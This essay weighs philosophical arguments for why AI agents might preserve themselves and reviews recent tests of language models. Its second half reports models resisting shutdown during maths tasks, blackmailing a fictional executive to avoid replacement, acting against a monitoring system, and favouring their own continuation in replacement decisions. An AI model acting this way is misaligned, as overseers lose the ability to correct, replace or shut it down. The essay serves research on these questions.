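Bostrom suggested that keeping a goal can matter more to an agent than surviving. The cataloguing program, for example, would rather be deleted and replaced by a better successor than run with a different goal. Miller and colleagues' AI instead gives up half its goal to stay switched on. Both agents do what best serves their present goals. Whether an agent should sacrifice its survival or its goal depends on its circumstances.

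Miller and colleagues also describe how survival might gradually replace an agent's other goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals to please them. An AI with a few powerful rivals might make some changes. But if many AIs were competing so fiercely that a slight disadvantage could be fatal, they predict that each would give up almost all of its original goal in favour of one optimised for survival. The argument is informal and depends on agents being able to read each other's goals reliably. If it is right, though, an agent that first valued survival only as a means of making paperclips could come to have survival as almost its entire goal.

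Their AI also briefly considers destroying itself. After changing its goal, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a program that will turn it back into a paperclip maximiser, which would be a terrible outcome by its new goal. It decides that this is too unlikely to justify self-destruction, but the same reasoning could have favoured self-destruction if the probability had been higher.

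### If agents don't keep their goals

If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent can drop its goal without being irrational, and it then loses any reason to survive for the sake of that goal. The cataloguing program, for example, could respond to its approaching shutdown by giving up its goal of cataloguing.

A program has less reason to keep running if it expects its goal to change, even by accident. Suppose it would certainly finish the catalogue if it ran until eight with its goal intact, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a fault will make it abandon the catalogue at six. Running until eight then gives it only a 60 per cent chance of finishing. The last two hours, and any precautions to secure them, are therefore worth less to it than they would be without the risk of a fault.

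The reasoning behind the timing problem may also apply to shutdown. If the operators switch the program off permanently at six, it has no goals at eight, when the catalogue is still incomplete. It therefore never fails to achieve a goal it still has. If this were enough to avoid irrationality, instrumental rationality would never require any agent to survive for the sake of a later result.

This reasoning seems to excuse too much. A father who wants his children to have money after his death, but lets his life insurance lapse out of laziness, has clearly failed to take the means to something he wanted, even though he will have no goals by the time they need the money. Southan and colleagues restrict their exception to cases where the missing means is the goal itself, so it doesn't cover him. But their reason for the exception would excuse him too, which counts against that reason.

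An agent can also give up its goal and still have a reason to survive. Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent might rewrite its utility function and then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. They add that it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which would happen. The outcome depends largely on how the agent scores being off, as it does with other reward schemes. If the new function also gives a perfect score to every future in which the agent is off, the agent loses nothing by being shut down.

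### Do ends have to be worth pursuing?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that rationality cannot consist only of means-end reasoning, because we are not required to take the means to our ends unless we have reason to pursue those ends.

Suppose a man says he intends to get fit but never exercises. If having an end is only being disposed to pursue it, we could accuse him of failing to take the means to his end, but we could equally conclude that fitness isn't his end. To accuse him of a mistake, we need to say that he is committed to getting fit even though he never exercises. Korsgaard thinks this commitment must come from his regarding fitness as a good thing to pursue, and not merely from his wanting it.

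If she is right, it is misleading to say that the cataloguing program *ought* to stay on because its goal is a complete catalogue. The program has never judged the catalogue worth completing, so the goal has no authority over the program. Omohundro's advice to the chess player would have the same problem if chess were not worth playing.

Like Smithies' theory of desire, Korsgaard's argument is about justification, and it doesn't tell us whether the program will edit the schedule.

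According to Sharadin's summary, Korsgaard also argues that all rational agents have a reason to value their own capacity for having goals, whatever those goals are. An agent loses this capacity when it stops existing, so an agent that valued it might have a more direct reason to survive, one that didn't depend on any particular task.

Sharadin calls the argument influential but controversial. Korsgaard uses it to defend morality, not self-preservation. Valuing a capacity also doesn't always mean making it last as long as possible. A person who dies to save several strangers may highly value the capacity to choose one's goals, both in them and in herself. It is also hard to see how the argument could apply to a purely calculative agent, which doesn't choose or evaluate its final goals.

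### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) ask whether a machine could be clever enough to worry about its survival without also being able to question its goals. They argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on two different ideas of intelligence. The prediction that AI will escape human control assumes general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal assumes instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has.

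Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They think general intelligence involves this ability to look at a wider picture.

A chess engine poses no threat because it can't step outside the game and see that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a machine that can do this from also considering whether winning matters. They imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Supporters of the usual argument expect it to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

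The line is less arbitrary than they suggest. The machine can't win while it is off, and it needs to know this fact about cause and effect in order to plan. The claim that some things matter more than Go is about value. The machine could understand that people believe this, and use that knowledge to predict what they will do, without itself ranking anything above Go. Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to a paperclip maximiser that was about to turn you into paperclips. You could point out an error in its arithmetic, but a moral argument for sparing you wouldn't change its plans unless sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

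Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply, that a machine could have moral insight without being motivated by it. They answer that this is an extra assumption that needs its own defence, since some philosophers follow Kant in thinking that anyone who truly sees that an act is right has some motivation to do it. Bostrom says that Hume's opposing view supports his orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it.

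Defenders of the convergence argument can also say that they chose the narrow idea of intelligence in order to make predictions. They need only claim that if a machine that cares only about Go selects its acts by their effects on its chances of winning, and can foresee being turned off, it will tend to select acts that keep it on. They can claim this without calling the machine wise, or rational in every sense. Korsgaard could accept the prediction and still deny that the machine has any good reason to stay on.

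This is a good reply, but the prediction it defends covers only machines that plan in the wider world and never revise their final goals on reflection. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so we know that general intelligence can include this ability. They don't show that every generally intelligent machine must have it, but we can't infer that a machine lacks this ability merely from its skill at planning.

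### Would reflection favour survival?

Suppose the cataloguing program could reflect on its ends. It might decide that the catalogue is valuable and that nobody else will finish it, and so have the same reason to keep running as before. It might decide that the catalogue is worthless, and lose that reason without gaining any reason to be off. Or it might conclude that the library should spend the money for the server's electricity on fire doors instead, and ask the operators to switch it off.

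The program could also find a reason to survive that is unrelated to catalogues. Southan and colleagues' argument assumes an AI without well-being, but Southan acknowledges that an AI might have some. If running went well for the program, it might judge that its life was worth continuing for its own sake, though it could also favour ending its life if running went badly.

Müller and Cannon show how unpredictable such reflection could be. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept this view. A machine that could reach that conclusion about humanity could presumably also conclude that its own existence should end.

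A reflective agent that wants to do whatever is worthwhile, but doesn't yet know what that is, might have a temporary reason to stay on. It can't act on the answer if it is switched off before learning it. But people could also find the answer and act on it. And if the agent trusts its operators' judgement, it may take their decision to switch it off as evidence about what is worthwhile, as the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* does.

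How much reflection could change an agent's desires also depends on whether Hume was right. In the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one participant took the broadly Humean view that ethical reasoning weighs our existing desires against each other but can't create new ones. On this view, people have many conflicting desires to weigh, but a program that only wanted a complete catalogue would have none, so it would still want to run until eight however long it reflected.

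## What have tests of present AI systems found?

We stipulated the goals of the agents in the earlier examples. Nobody writes such a goal into a modern language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. They then train it further to follow instructions, be helpful and solve problems. So researchers have to work out from its behaviour whether it prefers running to being off.

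It is difficult to tell why a model resists shutdown because several causes can produce the same behaviour. The model may be trying to finish a task. It may have misread its instructions and be treating the shutdown notice as an obstacle it is supposed to get around. It may be imitating the AIs in science fiction stories, many of which were in its pretraining data. Or it may value its own existence regardless of what that existence is useful for. A good test changes one feature of the situation and checks whether the resistance stops.

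| Why the model resists | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| It wants to finish a task | The task is done, or another system will do it just as well |
| It misread its instructions | Clearer instructions |
| It is imitating stories about AI | A less dramatic situation, or different stories in training |
| It values its own existence | None of these alone |

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

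Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety company Palisade Research, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

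Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. Much like the coffee robot, the models had an assigned task and no information suggesting that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

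Other accounts of Palisade's research give very different figures for Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions *raised* its resistance to shutdown from 93 to 97 per cent. The position of the instructions may explain part of the gap. Thorstad describes an instruction in the user's message, but Palisade also tried putting it in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. If position makes that much difference, a strong preference for surviving is unlikely to be the main cause of the resistance, because shutdown has the same consequences for the model wherever the instruction appears.

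Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad reports that all three models stopped resisting shutdown once the team also explained how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. The models still complied when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced. In another version, the team asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

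These results fit the first two explanations in the table. Once the models had submitted their answers, they had no unfinished task to protect. Gemini also seems to have misunderstood its situation in many of the original runs. In a third of the runs in which it didn't comply immediately, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. However, the team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most often in Palisade's experiments.

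Clearer instructions could have stopped the resistance in two ways. They could have cleared up a misunderstanding, leaving the models with no reason to avoid shutdown. Or the models could still have had a reason to avoid it, but given more weight to obeying. The second possibility is Thorstad's point about agents with several goals. The models would comply fully in either case, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the compliance rate alone.

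Palisade also tried telling models that if they shut down, they would never run again. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that this warning in particular seemed to provoke disobedience, and that the researchers speculated about its dramatic wording. The models may have disobeyed because they care about their own existence, or because they could not finish the problems later if they never ran again. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the warning after a model has finished its work.

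Palisade replied publicly to critics who blamed unclear instructions. Its researchers thought neither unclear instructions nor "survival behavior" could be the whole explanation. According to Live Science, they thought it most likely that some models learn during reinforcement learning to prioritize completing tasks over carefully following instructions. Such models would prefer to finish their tasks, and survival would be a means to that end. Palisade and its critics therefore disagree less than headlines about a "survival drive" suggest.

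### Threats of replacement

Chin describes a study for the AI company Anthropic in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models ordinary business tasks and access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and was having an affair. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to blackmail him.

Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Chin notes that the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. The argument that having a goal leads an agent to protect itself assumes that no better act is available, and the researchers made that assumption true in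 this test.

In most versions, the model had a goal that its replacement might not share, so it could have been protecting the goal rather than itself. The researchers therefore tried a version without this conflict, in which the model had no particular goal and the emails said that the new system had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

This is harder to explain as a means to an end. Like the coffee robot with a better stand-in, a model that cared only about the company's business should have accepted its successor. But some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the successor's priorities, and an agent that doubts its successor has an instrumental reason to stay. Omohundro similarly expected each copy of a program to trust itself more than the others. Other models wrote that self-preservation was critical, or assumed that because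 they had served the company well, replacing them must be bad for it. The researchers said they couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, how much from poor reasoning about the company's interests, and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test, so we can't assume that the models were just playing along with an obvious test. This makes the result more worrying, although a model can treat a situation as real and still do what it has learned AIs do in stories.

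Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, varied the strength of the model's goal. According to Chin, Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a goal to pursue at all costs and let the model find messages about its upcoming replacement.

When strongly instructed to pursue its goal, the model took steps to avoid being replaced in about 2 per cent of tests and acted against the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. Without that instruction, it acted against the monitoring system in less than 1 per cent. We would expect this difference if the model was protecting its goal, but it may also have taken the strong instruction as a hint about what the experimenters wanted to see.

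### Stories about machines

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training after pretraining had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover it. They concluded that this gap in training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary conversations, not situations in which it could use tools. They think the model treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters.

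In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Means-end reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because a name has no effect on which acts would help an agent achieve its goal. The difference would make sense if the model had learned good conduct as part of a character called Claude and partly dropped it when playing somebody else.

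Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fiction about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because good examples might reduce bad behaviour whatever its cause.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, lowered the rate just as much.

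According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test. But Kutasov and colleagues say they trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. They found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those Sonnet had been trained on. A zero therefore shows that a model no longer resorts to blackmail in this kind of scenario, but is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

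*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four further kinds of misconduct in leading models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers, and mislabelling. A model can do any of these without being under threat, so they are not in themselves evidence of self-preservation.

There is also little evidence of such behaviour in ordinary use. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it had not seen this sort of misconduct in real deployments of Claude. The same article describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems. It found 698 cases in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. This category is broad, so we can't tell from the total how many cases, if any, involved avoiding shutdown.

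Training can also create a preference for continuing to run. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that treat the AI's continued operation as worth protecting. For example, the answer to "Are you alive?" is that the model isn't alive biologically, but shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios. In each one, the model talked with another AI for up to eight turns, and a third AI scored the model's self-preserving behaviour from 1 to 10. In a conversation that scored 8, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but didn't refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

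Nearly all the reasons in these training answers are about usefulness, such as working relationships the model has built up and jobs it hasn't finished. But the model gives these reasons because it learned to, and it might give them even where they didn't apply. A model's arguments for its own survival are therefore poor evidence of whether survival is a means or an end for it.

### One model in two roles

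Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't rely on a model's own explanation. The model decides whether a company should replace its AI system with a new one. It sees both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system is better on average. It makes the decision twice with the same scores, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the new one.

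| As the current system, it recommends | As the new system, it recommends | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Replacement | Consistent |
| No change | No change | Consistent |
| No change | Replacement | Self-preservation |
| Replacement | No change | Self-deprecation |

A sensible adviser could recommend keeping the old system, since switching has costs and the improvement may be small. But its advice shouldn't depend on which system it is. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it is cast as that system, but recommends replacing it when cast as the new one.

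This test measures more directly than the others whether models want to survive even when survival isn't useful for their task. In the maths test, staying on helped the model finish its task. Here the replacement would do the company's work better, so a model that cared only about that work would have no reason to favour itself.

Migliarini and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios, varied in wording, in which a new AI system could replace the current one. The new system was better by up to five percentage points, and by about two on average. In one scenario, it scored higher on all three tests, by between 0.9 and 8.7 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recommended keeping itself when it was given the role of the current system, citing its integration with the company's safety and regulatory arrangements, which were not mentioned in the scenario. It recommended the replacement when it was given the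 role of the new system.

Of the 23 models tested, 13 had a self-preservation rate above 40 per cent. The table shows some of the models, with each one's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult question-answering test, as a rough measure of ability.

| Model | Self-preservation rate | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% | 65.9% |
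| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 83.4% |

The self-preservation rate doesn't simply rise or fall with ability. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from the same company and both score well on GPQA, but GPT-5.2's rate is three times as high.

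A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25 per cent, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's 26.7 per cent is hard to interpret on its own. Random answers would also produce self-deprecation in 25 per cent of scenarios. Migliarini and colleagues give the full breakdown for six models, and five of them showed self-deprecation in at most 1 per cent of scenarios, so those five weren't guessing. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured itself in about 4 per cent of scenarios and the other system in 24 per cent.

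The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two points better. Models playing the current system often cited switching costs or operational risks, but the same models dismissed these concerns when playing the new system. As the gap grew, models accepted replacement more often.

### Survival or advocacy?

A model might treat the role in its prompt as a side to argue for, much as a lawyer can argue for either side without wanting to be the client. Some of the prompts encourage this. In one, the model is told that it must speak as the system described, and in another it is asked whether the company should "fight to retain it". In one example, the model acknowledges in its reasoning that the new system looks better on every test, and then lists points it could use to argue for keeping the old one.

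Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, in which the model compares the two systems as an outside evaluator. For the models they compared, the advice a model gave in the new system's role agreed with its neutral advice more often than not, while its advice in the current system's role often agreed at or below the rate expected by chance. They conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from models resisting replacement when they are in the current system's role.

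This comparison shows that the role distorts the model's advice, but it doesn't show why. Because the new system is better, an advocate for the old one will disagree with a neutral judge more often than an advocate for the new one will. We would see the same pattern if the model had no interest in surviving and simply argued for its side. A better comparison would cast the model as a salesperson for the old system, who keeps existing whatever the company decides. If its advice were just as biased, we wouldn't need a preference for survival to explain the result.

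Changes to the prompt had large effects on Qwen3-30B. The rate for its Instruct version, which answers without extended reasoning, was normally 76.6 per cent. It fell to 67.9 per cent when the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 48.3 per cent when the prompt told the model to put the company's interests above its own. An explicit instruction to accept replacement reduced it to 32.1 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues interpret this remaining third as a sign that the bias competes with instructions. It could also reflect a conflict between two instructions, one to accept replacement and one to speak for the current system.

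More reasoning generally reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot. Qwen3-8B's rate was 85.6 per cent with reasoning turned off and 41.6 per cent with it on. If models favoured themselves because they had calculated that survival was useful, we might expect more calculation to strengthen the bias. Reasoning could have reduced it by helping a model recognise that the better system serves the company better, or by helping it guess what the testers wanted.

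To look for evidence of such guessing, Migliarini and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of two models to make them less aware of being tested. If the models had been hiding a preference for survival, the adjustment should have raised their rates. One model's rate stayed at about 56 per cent. The other's fell from 33 to 22 per cent, though its results varied widely between runs. They couldn't make this adjustment to Claude Haiku 4.5, which used phrases such as "conflict of interest" in 43 per cent of its outputs. Its low rate could reflect good judgement or an awareness of what the test was about.

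The bias also persisted in a version of the test where keeping the current system would do the company more harm, because that system was more likely to produce malicious or insecure code. Six models still had rates between 31 and 78 per cent, with three scoring higher than in the ordinary test and three lower. An agent that only calculated how best to serve the company's interests would have become more willing to be replaced.

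Finally, the researchers gave models their real names and the published scores of real competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89 per cent of the time, but accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent, although both had stronger scores than it did. A model might favour its own family because it regards a successor as a continuation of itself, because it expects the successor to share its goals, or because it has learned to speak well of its maker's products. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

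Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues therefore warn that a low self-preservation rate doesn't prove that a model is weighing the evidence well, since it may just defer to any potential replacement. Some very small models also had low self-preservation rates because they didn't understand that they were supposed to be the system facing replacement.

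### Are these models reasoning from means to ends?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. It rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence but the studies have serious limitations. It finds no strong grounds in any of the 19 studies for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025. According to the review, weak evidence about those models doesn't refute the theoretical arguments, which may apply only to more capable ones.

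The maths test comes closest to the situation those arguments describe. Nobody had given the models survival as a goal, but staying on helped them finish the task, and several of them resisted being shut down. In the DeepMind team's version, the resistance stopped when the task ended. This is some evidence that a system can protect itself for purely instrumental reasons, as Cullen and colleagues' coin-collecting language model seems to have done. It is also evidence that such reasons can be weak, since a clear instruction outweighed them for most models. But the task was only a page of maths problems, and the same instruction might not be enough if a model had a more important task.

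In the two-role test, by contrast, models argued for staying even when a better system was ready to do the work. A purely calculative agent devoted to that work would not do this. Unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5, such an agent would also object to a replacement that was worse at the job. If a model's attitude to its own replacement depends on its role, its name or the stories in its training, it isn't simply working out the best means to a fixed end. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent that does so would prefer its own continued existence.
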